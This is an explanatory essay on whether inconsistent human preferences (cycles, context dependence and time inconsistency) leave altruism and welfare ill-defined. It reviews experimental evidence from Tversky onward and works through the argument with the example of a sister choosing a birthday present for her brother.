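# Whether inconsistent human preferences undermine altruism, self-interest and every other thing an agent might maximise

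## What is the dispute, and what do its terms mean?

Decision theory, welfare economics and much of ethics describe people by their preferences, meaning how they rank the things that might happen. Economists use these rankings to predict what people will buy. Many economists, and some philosophers, also use them to judge how well off a person is, because they think people do better by getting more of what they prefer. But a person can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Preferences can also shift with the way a seller or a doctor presents the options, and reverse as time passes. If a person's preferences are inconsistent, it is unclear what would be best for that person, and so unclear what anyone trying to do the best for others is aiming at.

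The dispute appears in a short online exchange among people interested in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. One writer held that altruism implies a naive model of human cognition. A commenter took this to mean that altruism is a poor concept because humans are inconsistent, and replied that the argument proves too much, since it would also rule out ideas that the writer presumably wants to keep. The commenter saw no reason why self-interest should be less vulnerable, and thought the criticism would apply equally to any concept that one might want to maximise, so it would not count against altruism in particular.

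We can call this reply the parity objection. Even if it succeeds, altruism may still be an ill-defined aim, but the critic can no longer reject altruism because human preferences are inconsistent and still keep self-interest. Whether the objection succeeds is harder to settle, and depends on what "inconsistent" and "maximise" mean.

### Preferences, and how they fail to fit together

To prefer tea to coffee is to rank tea above coffee, but writers disagree about what this ranking is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists regard a preference as an attitude: a judgement that one option is better or more desirable, which helps to explain the person's choices. Revealed preference theory, popular among economists, identifies the preference with the choice itself, or with the disposition to make it. A person's choices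 can easily differ from their attitudes. In *Choice, Preferences and Utility* (2015), the economist Mark Dean describes buying a bottle in a large wine shop. It is almost certainly not his favourite wine in the shop, because he has not looked at all the others. Inconsistent choices therefore do not necessarily show that what a person wants is inconsistent.

Preferences are complete when they compare every pair of options, as better, worse or equal. A diner who can compare any two dishes on a menu has complete preferences over that menu. Gaps in these comparisons arise when the options differ in kind. In the encyclopedia's example, which is a problem an altruist could face, it is doubtful that anyone should have to be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching sixty. There may be many such gaps if preferences are attitudes, but there are none if preferences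 are just choices, since a person who must act will do one thing or the other.

Preferences are transitive when anyone who prefers x to y, and y to z, also prefers x to z. For example, someone with transitive preferences who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice also prefers tea to juice. Preferring x to y, y to z and z to x is a cycle, which violates transitivity. The same entry describes how a car buyer could form a cycle in a way that seems sensible. She prefers B to A because she notices mainly speed, and B is faster. She prefers C to B because she notices mainly safety, and C is safer. But when she compares A and C, she notices mainly looks, and she prefers A if it is more attractive. Philosophers dispute whether she has made any mistake. The entry cites Larry Temkin for the view that nothing requires transitivity in such a case, and John Broome for the view that transitivity is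 part of the meaning of "better", so her three preferences cannot all be correct judgements of which car is better.

Coarse perception can also produce a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) retells a case about three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. Box 1 beats box 2 on its red ball and ties with it on the other two colours. Box 2 beats box 3 on green alone, and box 3 beats box 1 on blue alone. The buyer must therefore find box 3's red ball exactly as attractive as each of the other reds, although she prefers box 1's red to box 2's. One would expect this if box 3's red lies between the other two and is too close to either for her to see a difference. Transitivity can also fail without a cycle of strict preferences. Suppose a thousand cups of coffee each contain one more grain of sugar than the last, starting from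 none. No one can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker is indifferent between each cup and the next, yet she may clearly prefer the cup with no sugar to the cup with 999 grains.

A context-dependent preference changes with how the options are presented or with what other options are available. In the encyclopedia's example, Erna is a polite dinner guest who will not take the last apple in the basket. Offered an apple or nothing, she takes nothing, but if the basket also holds an orange, she takes the apple. Adding the orange, which she does not want, reverses her ranking of the other two options. In a companion example, a visitor who would gladly stay for tea goes home when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine.

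Neither of these people looks irrational, and Broome's treatment of such cases explains why. If the surroundings change how a person sees an option, a full description of the option should mention them. "The last apple" is then a different option from "an apple, with an orange left over", and Erna is consistent. The same reasoning could be applied to a shopper who buys mince labelled "80 per cent lean" but refuses the same mince labelled "20 per cent fat", on the grounds that she cares about labels, but if every difference in presentation makes a new option, nobody can ever have inconsistent preferences. Anyone who calls people inconsistent therefore relies on a view about which differences between options are real.

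A preference between two dated outcomes is time-inconsistent if it reverses as the dates approach, even though the person has learned nothing new. Dean (2022), in *Time Preferences*, gives a familiar example of someone who chooses a burger for lunch today but a salad for next Wednesday. If the salad still appeals on Wednesday, the person has a taste for variety rather than an inconsistent preference. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences, a person prefers one apple today to two tomorrow but, when asked today, prefers two apples in 51 days to one in 50. If she is still as keen on immediate apples on day 50, she will take the single apple, reversing her earlier preference.

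Impatience alone does not produce this pattern. Suppose that she discounts all future goods at a constant rate r per day, so that something worth v today is worth

$$\frac{v}{(1+r)^{t}}$$

when it lies t days off. Her comparison for days 50 and 51 is then today's comparison with both sides divided by the same number, $(1+r)^{50}$, and it has to come out the same way. What makes her reverse is a discount rate that is steep for the first day of waiting and shallow for the fifty-first.

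A maximand is the quantity that an agent is supposed to make as large as possible. A shopkeeper who sets prices to earn the most money has profit as a maximand.

### When numbers can stand for preferences

For a finite set of options, the link between consistent preferences and maximising is exact. Write x ≽ y for "this person ranks x at least as high as y". Both the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory and Dean state the theorem: it is possible to give each option a number u such that

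$$u(x) \geq u(y) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad x \succcurlyeq y$$

if and only if the person's preferences are complete and transitive. A higher number then always means a preferred option, and equal numbers mean indifference.

Any ranking that numbers can represent must be complete and transitive, because one of any two numbers is always at least as great as the other, and "at least as great as" is transitive. Conversely, numbers can represent any complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options. Let u(x) be the number of options that x ranks at least as high as, counting x itself. If someone prefers tea to both coffee and juice and is indifferent between those two, u is 3 for tea and 2 for each of the others. If x ranks at least as high as y, then by transitivity it ranks at least as high as everything y does, so u(x) is at least as great as u(y). If x ranks strictly higher, u(x)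 is strictly greater, because x is included in its own count but not in y's. Since the ranking is complete, these cases cover every pair of options.

With a cycle the attempt collapses in one line. If x is preferred to y, y to z, and z to x, the numbers would have to satisfy

$$u(x) > u(y) > u(z) > u(x),$$

and no number is greater than itself. The coffee drinker defeats the numbering differently, since her indifference between neighbours forces all thousand cups to have the same number while her preference for the unsweetened cup forbids it. It takes very little evidence to show a cycle. Dean gives the smallest case, three choices from three pairs: x over y, y over z, z over x. No complete and transitive ranking can account for them.

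Economists call u a utility function, but its numbers represent only the order of a person's preferences, so 100, 1 and 1 would do as well for the three drinks as 3, 2 and 2. Comparing averages of these numbers is meaningless, because the result can change when the order doesn't. In the encyclopedia's example, one pair of options has utilities 2 and 4, which average 3, and another has 0 and 5, which average 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps all four options in the same order but raises the second average to 5, above the first. A person whose preferences are in good order can therefore maximise u without trying to get more of any particular thing, such as pleasure. An altruist who hopes to add up the good of several people will need numbers that represent more than order.

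The theorem also does not show that a person with inconsistent preferences has nothing to maximise, and the dispute about altruism depends partly on this limit. If her preferences form a cycle, she has no u to maximise, because no quantity always rises when she gets something she prefers. She can still maximise profit, years of life saved, or anything else that has a size. Her inconsistency would leave her with nothing to maximise only if the quantity maximised had to track her preferences.

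### Whose preferences, and whose good

Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes it as what is ultimately good for someone, rather than good merely as a means. It sorts theories of welfare into hedonist theories, desire theories and objective list theories, which hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. The preference-satisfaction theory is a desire theory which holds that a person's welfare consists in getting what they prefer. Few people defend it without qualification. David Schmidtz notes in *Reasons for Altruism* that many people have preferences whose satisfaction is not in their interest, and the theory's supporters usually count only preferences that pass some filter, such as those a person would have after calm and informed reflection. Inconsistent preferences threaten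 the idea of welfare most directly if a theory of this kind is true. If welfare consists in something else, inconsistency shows at most that preferences are poor evidence of it.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Kraut calls behaviour altruistic when it is motivated by a desire to benefit someone else for that person's sake, and he includes acts that prevent harm. Self-interested behaviour is motivated solely by the desire to benefit oneself. Philosophers also discuss a self-interest theory, which claims that each person has most reason to do what makes his or her own life, as a whole, go best.

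"Humans are inconsistent" can mean two things. The first is that the altruist's own preferences are inconsistent. For example, a donor might prefer paying for bed nets to paying for schools, schools to an eye hospital, and the eye hospital to bed nets. She cannot settle what to do, even if the people she would help know what they want. The second is that the people she hopes to help have inconsistent preferences. A man might ask on Monday for his grant in monthly sums, so that he will not spend it all at once, and on Friday, having learned nothing new, ask for the whole amount. A donor who consistently aims to give him what he thinks is best may still be stuck, because his judgements conflict.

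The critic's remark about a naive model of human cognition could refer to inconsistency in the donor or in the man she helps, and the two readings lead to different arguments. Inconsistency in the donor casts doubt on whether she has a settled aim of any kind, while inconsistency in the man casts doubt on whether her aim has a definite target. In self-interest the agent and the beneficiary are the same person, so both doubts apply to that person, which gives the parity objection its initial appeal.

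It is also unclear what is supposed to follow from inconsistent preferences. From the man's two requests, someone might conclude that there is no fact about which arrangement is best for him, that several answers are equally good, or that one answer is right but nobody can find out which. These conclusions call for different conduct. If there is no fact, the donor has nothing to aim at in choosing between the two arrangements. If both answers are equally good, she may toss a coin. If the right answer is hidden, she faces ordinary uncertainty and ought to hedge.

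The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences draws a related distinction for gaps. Some gaps have exactly one proper filling, because the person has a full ranking and has yet to discover it by reflection. Others have several possible fillings, with nothing to settle which it will be. Others again have none, as perhaps when someone tries to rank the death of two acquaintances against the death of a friend. Gaps are missing preferences rather than circular ones, but the distinction carries over to a cycle of x over y, y over z and z over x. If exactly one of the three comparisons is a slip, there is a best option, though we may never learn which comparison to correct. If reversing any one of them would be as legitimate as reversing any other, three rankings are available, and each option comes top in one of them:

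| Comparison reversed | Ranking that results |
|---|---|
| z over x | x, y, z |
| x over y | y, z, x |
| y over z | z, x, y |

If all three comparisons stand, every option is worse than some other, and none is best.

A gap in a person's preferences does less damage than a cycle. Someone who cannot compare x with y, but prefers both to z, has two options that nothing beats, while someone with a cycle of three has none. Even a cycle may not affect comparisons outside it. However the man with the grant ranks monthly sums against a lump sum, he may on both Monday and Friday prefer either to getting no grant.

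## How inconsistent are people's preferences?

Many people choose differently when offered the same two gambles on different occasions. So when someone's three choices form a cycle, an experimenter has to work out whether the person's preferences really run in a circle or one of the choices was a slip. Psychologists and economists have argued about how to do this for more than fifty years.

### Cycles among gambles

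In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) tried to produce cyclic preferences by creating conditions in which people would adopt a particular rule. For example, an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable might choose the higher-scoring of two applicants if their scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise the more experienced one. Ann scores 100 and has six years' experience, Ben scores 103 and has four, and Carl scores 106 and has two. The employer prefers Ann to Ben and Ben to Carl on experience, but he prefers Carl to Ann because their scores differ by 6 points.

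Tversky built five gambles that invite the same rule:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so the small difference in chances between neighbouring gambles was hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to choose between neighbouring gambles by comparing the prizes, but between gambles a and e by comparing the chances of winning.

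Tversky first tested 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who leaned towards this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of the eight chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember. They knew that they would play one of their choices for money. Tversky counted a student as preferring x to y if the student chose x more than half the time. By this standard, six of the eight had cyclic preferences, all in the direction he had predicted, and he judged five of the six cases statistically significant. One student chose a over b in 75 per cent of trials, b over c in 85 per cent, c over d in 80 per cent and d over e in 85 per cent, but chose a over e in only 15 per cent.

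A student whom Tversky interviewed afterwards described the rule almost exactly. When asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." In a second experiment, on choosing college applicants, 15 of 36 students passed the screening. In their choices, 31 per cent of triples were intransitive, while Tversky would have expected 20 per cent from students who had transitive preferences but chose with some randomness. None of the 15 had noticed that their choices were intransitive. One said he must have made a mistake somewhere, but when he heard the rule, he called it a reasonable way to choose.

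Tversky was testing whether he could reliably produce cycles at all, so these figures are not estimates of how common cycles are in general. In his view, earlier experimenters, including Kenneth May with his imaginary marriage partners, had not conclusively produced reliable cycles. The cycles also depended on how he spaced the gambles. When he gave 36 new students a short version of the task, 13 showed the circular pattern with the original gambles, but only six did when he widened the gaps between the chances of winning.

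### Shifting rankings that look like cycles

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object to Tversky's majority standard. They imagine an academic adviser who teaches in a different building on each of three days and always meets her student at whichever of two places is nearer. On Mondays she ranks the alumni centre first, then the library, then the coffee shop. On Wednesdays she ranks the library first, then the coffee shop, then the alumni centre. On Fridays she ranks the coffee shop first, then the alumni centre, then the library. Over the term she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two times in three. Tversky's standard takes the majority choice in each pair as her preference, so it would give her a cycle even though her ranking is transitive every day.

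The authors therefore test for something that shifting rankings could not produce. Suppose that a person always has some transitive ranking in mind, though not always the same one. If she ranks x above y 90 per cent of the time and y above z 90 per cent of the time, both must hold together at least 80 per cent of the time, and whenever they do, she ranks x above z. Writing $P_{xy}$ for the probability that she chooses x over y, the general rule is

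$$P_{xy} + P_{yz} - P_{xz} \leq 1.$$

Tversky's student who rarely chose a over e chose a over d in 45 per cent of trials and d over e in 85 per cent. If these choices came from a ranking that shifted between trials, the student should have chosen a over e in at least 30 per cent, but did so in only 15 per cent. With just 20 trials per pair, however, Regenwetter and colleagues calculate that a shortfall this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.34). Only one of Tversky's eight students broke the rule by a statistically significant margin. If the ten students he screened out would all have passed, that is one failure in 18, about what a test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate would produce even if no one broke the rule.

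They then repeated the experiment with 18 undergraduates at the University of Illinois, without any screening. Each student made 818 choices across three sets of gambles: one with updated cash prizes, one with cash prizes and equal average values, and one with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. One student significantly broke the rule on both cash sets, and nobody did on the third. The test was reasonably sensitive, since in simulations it rejected about 77 per cent of randomly drawn alternatives.

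This is good evidence that Tversky's data do not establish cyclic preferences, but weaker evidence that people have none. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture of intransitive preferences might fit the same data. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, questions their assumption that a person draws a ranking afresh for every choice. People might instead keep one set of preferences for a whole block of trials and make occasional errors, which would require a different test. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found that many individuals broke the majority standard in predictable ways, though that standard is itself disputed.

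Other gambles may produce cycles more readily. Consider three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes: $2, $4 or $9 in lottery A, $1, $6 or $8 in B, and $3, $5 or $7 in C. All three pay $5 on average, but A pays more than B in five of the nine combinations of prizes, B pays more than C in five of nine, and C pays more than A in five of nine. Anyone who always takes the lottery more likely to pay the larger prize will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries on this principle and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of preference. Birnbaum has replied that shifting preferences combined with errors could also explain these results.

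The shifting-rankings account leaves part of the problem for altruism unsolved. The adviser always knows where she wants to meet, but if the university offered her a permanent office next to one of the three places, her daily rankings would not determine which she would like best. It would be even harder to help someone whose preferences vary without a reason as clear as a timetable.

### What fast choices reveal

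Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, try to separate nontransitive preferences from noise by timing people's choices. People take longer to choose and make more errors when two options are close in value to them. If cycles were only the result of noise, they should contain some slow choices.

Their formal test compares whole distributions of response times. Let $p(x,y)$ be the share of trials in which a person takes x over y, and $F(x,y)(t)$ the share of those choices that she makes within t seconds. The data reveal a preference for x if

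$$p(x,y)\,F(x,y)(t) \;\geq\; p(y,x)\,F(y,x)(t) \quad \text{for every } t,$$

and a strict preference if the left side is greater for some t. In words, whatever deadline we set, the choices that she makes before it must favour x at least as often as y. When the test reveals every preference around a circle, the authors conclude that no transitive preferences, with any pattern of noise, could have produced the data.

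They applied the test to two existing data sets, one from 60 people who made 960 choices each and the other from 30 people who made 200 choices each in a brain scanner. Many sequences of options were inconclusive. Among those where the test revealed every preference, cycles made up an average of 19 per cent per person in the larger data set and 14 per cent in the smaller. In one such cycle, a person in the scanner chose a 41 per cent chance of $400 over a 38 per cent chance of $425 in 65 per cent of trials, and chose the $425 gamble over a 35 per cent chance of $450 in 90 per cent, but chose the $450 gamble over the $400 gamble in 60 per cent.

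Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call this conclusive evidence, which seems too strong. Their result depends on the assumption that slower choices are closer to indifference, although psychologists have found this pattern in many kinds of task. The frequencies are also estimates. In the least consistent comparison in the person's cycle, they chose the preferred option 12 times out of 20, and a fair coin lands heads at least that often about one time in four. The timing adds information, but it comes from the same few trials. Still, when Alós-Ferrer and colleagues sorted choices by whether they were faster or slower than the person's median, every choice was fast in 54 per cent of apparent cycles in the larger data set and 90 per cent in the smaller. It is hard to see why cycles that come only from noise should contain so many fast choices.

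### Prices, anchors and snacks

Evidence that preferences depend on context is less contested. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 students to choose between pairs of bets and later to price each bet. One bet in each pair offered a good chance of a modest prize, and the other a small chance of a large one. Of the students, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one.

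Grether and Plott (1979) suspected that students who had nothing at stake were being careless. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, they used pairs of bets such as a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, with small losses otherwise. When the students played for real money, they priced the riskier bet higher in 70 per cent of the cases where they had chosen the safer one, up from 56 per cent when the stakes were imaginary. The opposite reversal occurred in only 13 per cent of cases with real money, so carelessness alone cannot explain the pattern.

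If the prices people give reflect their preferences, such a reversal is a cycle with money as the third option. Someone who values the long shot at $5 and the safer bet at $4 prefers the long shot to $4.50, and $4.50 to the safer bet, but chooses the safer bet over the long shot. Alternatively, people may work out prices and choices in different ways, without simply reading either off a ranking they already had.

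Irrelevant numbers can also affect how much people will pay. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, asked 55 business students whether they would buy various goods at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. The fifth of students with the highest digits offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest about $16. Yet nearly all the students, whatever their digits, valued the keyboard above a trackball. The size of the effect on prices is uncertain, since Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found much weaker effects.

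In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) tested whether choices reverse over time by offering snacks to 200 employees of firms in Amsterdam. The employees chose a snack for the following week, and when the time came they could choose again. Among those who made both choices when they were not expecting to be hungry, about three-quarters picked fruit in advance, but about 70 per cent took an unhealthy snack on the day. People who were hungry when they chose for the following week picked more unhealthy snacks, so some of the switching may come from misjudging a future appetite rather than from impatience. But if misjudged appetite were the only cause, we would not expect such a large shift among people who were not hungry on either occasion.

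### Do people stand by their inconsistencies?

A person who breaks a principle of consistent choice may reject the principle, or may have made what she would call a mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, which of six principles, including transitivity, they wanted their choices to follow. To make the answers count, the experimenters offered to use each principle to choose on the person's behalf. Someone who accepted transitivity and then chose A over B and B over C would automatically get A rather than C. Anyone who declined chose between A and C herself.

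About 85 per cent accepted a typical principle, and 83 per cent accepted transitivity. To check that people weren't just agreeing with whatever they read, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each principle, such as a rule that would give C rather than A. Only about one in ten accepted the opposites.

The same people then chose between lotteries that the experimenters had picked to produce violations. Of those who had endorsed transitivity, 43 per cent violated it. Across the six principles, people who had endorsed a principle broke it about as often as those who had not. The experimenters then showed people each principle they had broken beside the choices that conflicted with it, and let them change either, both or neither. In 47 per cent of cases people changed their lottery choices to fit the principle. In 13 per cent they gave up the principle, and in 37 per cent they left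 the conflict as it was.

Nielsen and Rehbeck read the 47 per cent as mistakes, since people changed their choices once they had more information. That seems right for those cases, but people left about half of the violations in place. They may not have cared about the conflict, may not have understood it, or may have wanted both the rule and the exception. Slovic and Tversky (1974) found more resistance in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*. Most people who had broken one principle of choice under uncertainty stuck to their choices after reading arguments for and against it.

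The method may push people towards the principles. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes experiments of this kind as involving some "education" or "preaching". The 47 per cent is also an average across six principles, some much more obvious than others, and Varaine has replicated the experiment with a focus on differences between them. Transitivity is only one of the six, so the average doesn't show what share of cycles people would correct.

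### Are choices about giving less consistent?

If inconsistency undermined altruism in particular, we might expect people to be less consistent when they divide money with others than when they choose for themselves. Economists can check this with a consistency test that applies to any kind of spending.

Suppose Dana has $12 to divide with a stranger, who receives $1 for every dollar she gives up. She keeps $4 and gives $8. On another occasion she has $8, and the stranger receives $3 for every dollar she gives up. This time she keeps $7, so the stranger gets $3. She could have chosen the second division on the first occasion with $2 left over, and the first division on the second occasion with $1.33 left over. Her choices therefore imply that she prefers each division to the other. No ranking on which more money for either person is better can account for both choices.

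The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends this idea to longer chains. A choice reveals that Dana likes x at least as much as y if she took x when she could afford y, and strictly more if y would have left some of her budget unspent. Her choices satisfy GARP unless a chain of these comparisons leads from x to y and another choice reveals that she likes y strictly more than x. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that choices satisfy GARP exactly when some utility function in which more is always better can account for all of them.

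A companion index measures how serious a person's violations are by how much we must cut their budgets to remove the contradictions. The score is the fraction of each budget that remains, so a perfectly consistent person scores 1. Dana scores about 0.83, because her contradiction disappears once we cut both budgets by a sixth.

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, gave 176 students eight or eleven such problems, varying both the budget and the price of giving. More than 98 per cent of the students made choices consistent with maximising some utility function, if we overlook very small violations. About a quarter were simply selfish, and anyone who always keeps everything is consistent. The rest gave in varying ways, and nearly all of them were consistent too.

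With so few problems, a student might avoid contradictions by luck. In *Individual Preferences for Giving*, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007) therefore gave 76 students 50 problems each, enough that random choices would almost certainly conflict. Few people are perfectly consistent over so many decisions, but most of the students came close enough for a utility function to describe their giving well. Choi, Fisman and colleagues (2007) used much the same method in *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty* and got a similar result when students chose among risky prospects for themselves.

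GARP cannot detect every kind of inconsistency. It compares choices at different prices, so a person can pass it and still respond to how an experimenter sets up the choice. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, found that about 71 per cent of people gave something to a stranger when they could only give or keep. When people could also take a dollar from the stranger, about 35 per cent gave. Different people faced the two situations, so the experiment did not show any individual reversing a choice, but the drop suggests that many would. Like the polite guest's decision to take an apple, the decision to give seems to depend on what other options are available.

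Choices about giving therefore seem to depend on context, as choices about gambles and keyboards do, but they do not seem unusually inconsistent. These experiments give no reason to single out altruism on the grounds that altruists' own preferences are inconsistent. They also do not test whether the people an altruist wants to help have inconsistent preferences, because the stranger in them only receives money and is never asked to rank any options.

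### How common, how large and how stable?

No experimenter has drawn a random sample of the decisions people make in ordinary life. Most of these researchers chose gambles or goods that they expected to produce inconsistent choices, so their figures show how often people can be inconsistent under those conditions. Even then, people differ widely. In the larger data set that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues analysed, cycles made up between 2 and 40 per cent of each person's conclusive sequences. In the smaller one, the range was 0 to 50 per cent.

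Cycles usually involve small stakes. The most common cycles in those data arose when people accepted a series of small trade-offs and then rejected the large trade-off they added up to. In Tversky's experiment, the expected values of gambles a and e, the two extremes, differed by 37 cents. Reversals between choosing and pricing are much more common, at least with bets designed to cause them, and anchors may change the prices people give by a large factor.

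Some inconsistencies are also stable. The students Tversky tested kept up their patterns over five weeks, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found no significant difference in the rate of cycles between the first and second halves of a session, so simple fatigue or inattention is an unlikely explanation. But many people will correct an inconsistency when they see it, and people's rankings are steadiest when they value the options very differently. They are much easier to sway when asked how much better one thing is than another, or what it is worth in dollars.

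## Why might inconsistent preferences make altruism and welfare ill-defined?

Ruth wants to give her brother Leo a birthday present, and she wants it to be whatever is best for him. She is considering a year's gym membership, some concert tickets and a coffee machine, which all cost the same. If Leo's preferences are inconsistent, a critic can argue that Ruth has nothing definite to aim at:

1. Altruism aims at the welfare of other people.
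2. A person's welfare consists in getting what they prefer.
3. Satisfying someone's preferences more rather than less requires a ranking of the options by that person.
4. People's preferences supply no such ranking.
5. So the aim of altruism is undefined.

Premise 1 is close to a definition, so most people who object to the argument deny one of the others. People who think welfare consists in pleasure, or in things that are good for us whether or not we want them, deny premise 2. People who think Ruth can manage with an incomplete ranking deny premise 3, at least if "ranking" means a complete one. Economists who try to reconstruct a consistent ranking from inconsistent choices deny premise 4, though the economist Robert Sugden doubts that they can succeed. The parity objection replaces "other people" with "oneself" in premise 1 and keeps the rest of the argument, without denying any of the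 premises.

The psychologist Nick Chater defends nearly all of this argument. In *What is the point of behavioural public policy?* (2022), he claims that people are systematically inconsistent, rather than biased away from some rational standard, and that utility is therefore not well defined for individuals or as an aim of public policy. He is writing about governments, but his reasoning would apply equally to Ruth.

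### A cycle leaves no best present

Suppose Leo prefers the membership to the tickets, the tickets to the coffee machine, and the coffee machine to the membership. Whatever Ruth buys, he would rather have had one of the others.

Premise 2 makes this worse. Ruth could buy the coffee machine, then exchange it for the tickets, the tickets for the membership, and the membership for the coffee machine. Leo prefers what he gets to what he gives up in each exchange, so if welfare is getting what one prefers, each exchange makes him better off. But he ends up with the coffee machine he started with, so he can't be better off than he was at the start. Either one of his preferences doesn't count towards his welfare, or welfare is something other than getting what one prefers.

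The problem may not extend far beyond these three presents. If Leo would rather have a weekend in Lisbon than any of them, there is a best present, and the cycle matters only if Ruth can't afford Lisbon. But other options can join the cycle. If Leo prefers the tickets to a £100 voucher and the voucher to the coffee machine, the voucher becomes part of a cycle of four. This is most likely when the options are close in value, and the cycles found in experiments usually involve small stakes. Researchers also still dispute how often people have cyclic preferences, so a critic who relies on cycles alone has a weak case for premise 4.

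### Context and time give Leo several rankings

The evidence that people's choices depend on context is much better. Chater describes experiments in which Eldar Shafir asked people to decide between an option that was middling in every way and one with some very good features and some very bad ones. Most people named the mixed option when asked which they would select, and most also named it when asked which they would reject. Leo might do the same with the gym membership, which would make him fit but get him out of bed at six. He might pick it if Ruth asks which present he would like, but also name it if she asks which one to cross off.

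According to Chater, people make up a justification on the spot. They look for reasons in favour when they have to select and reasons against when they have to reject, and a conflicted option offers both. With Konstantinos Tsetsos and Marius Usher, he found the same pattern using streams of numbers on a screen. People watched samples from two sources that had the same average but varied by different amounts. They tended to select the more variable source when asked to select one, and to reject it when asked to reject one. Chater concludes that there is generally no fact about what we prefer before someone asks us.

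The experiment doesn't fully support that claim. The two sources had the same average, so neither was clearly better, and people had little basis for choosing except whichever numbers caught their attention. We can't infer that they would both select and reject a source that paid twice as much.

Even so, where the question does change her answer, Ruth has two rankings and no obvious reason to choose one over the other. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who want governments to steer people gently towards better choices, accept something similar about a cafeteria where customers take whatever is at the front. In a passage that Sugden (2023) quotes, they write that if the arrangement of the food significantly affects what people choose, the customers' true preferences "do not formally exist".

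Time can divide Leo's preferences too. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give an example that happens to involve a gym. Joining costs 1 unit of value, exercising costs 16, and the benefits of exercise, which come one step later, are worth 30. Since Ruth is paying, the cost of joining can stand for the bother of signing up. Leo divides the value of anything one step away by 2 and anything two steps away by 3. Before he joins, the plan of joining and exercising is worth

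$$-1 - \frac{16}{2} + \frac{30}{3} = 1,$$

which is better than the 0 he gets by staying away. Once he is a member and has to decide whether to exercise, exercising is worth

$$-16 + \frac{30}{2} = -1,$$

so he would rather go home.

Skalse and Abate describe three ways for such a person to act. A resolute Leo sticks to his first plan and exercises. A naive Leo joins, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated Leo foresees that he would go home, so he turns the present down. They point out that no plan is unambiguously better than another any longer. Ruth could side with the Leo who wants to join or with the Leo who wants to go home, but under premise 2 she has no reason to favour either, because both preferences are his. She might give more weight to the preference he has for longer, or to the one he forms when he is calm, but then she is relying on a view about which preferences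 matter that does not come from Leo's own preferences.

Chater proposes giving up welfare as the aim and asking instead whether people have agreed to a policy, or would have agreed if they had known the facts. This may not avoid the problem. He also holds that there is generally no well-defined answer to what people would agree to under ideal conditions, and Leo's agreement to a gym membership may depend on how Ruth puts the question as much as his preference does.

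### Is one of Leo's choices a mistake?

In *On choice inconsistency*, Adam Oliver (2024), who works on social policy at the London School of Economics, argues that Ruth usually has no right to dismiss going home as a mistake. He complains that most behavioural economists still think people ought to be consistent and so put inconsistent choices down to error, which he calls an "error error".

Oliver gives two reasons. One is that a planner cannot know all the desires behind a person's choices, so she can't tell which of two conflicting choices is wrong, and she is likely to assume that other people share her tastes. Many pensioners regret not having saved more, and economists often conclude that they were short-sighted when young. Oliver says that the young may fail to foresee what they will want at seventy, but that the old may also have forgotten what they wanted at thirty. He doesn't think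 it helps to ask people what they want on reflection, either. A smoker who says he wants to quit may be saying what he thinks the interviewer wants to hear, or forgetting how much he enjoys smoking.

Oliver's other reason is that neither choice has to be wrong, because the context can change what something is worth to the person choosing. A customer may take the cake at the front of the counter because it looks fresher there.

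These reasons support the critic to different degrees. If Ruth just can't find out which choice is mistaken, her aim is still well defined. If both choices are right in their own contexts, Leo has a ranking in each context, and Ruth needs to know which one he will be in when he uses the present. Premise 4 follows only if the present has to suit him in several contexts, as a year's gym membership would, and nothing settles how much each context should count.

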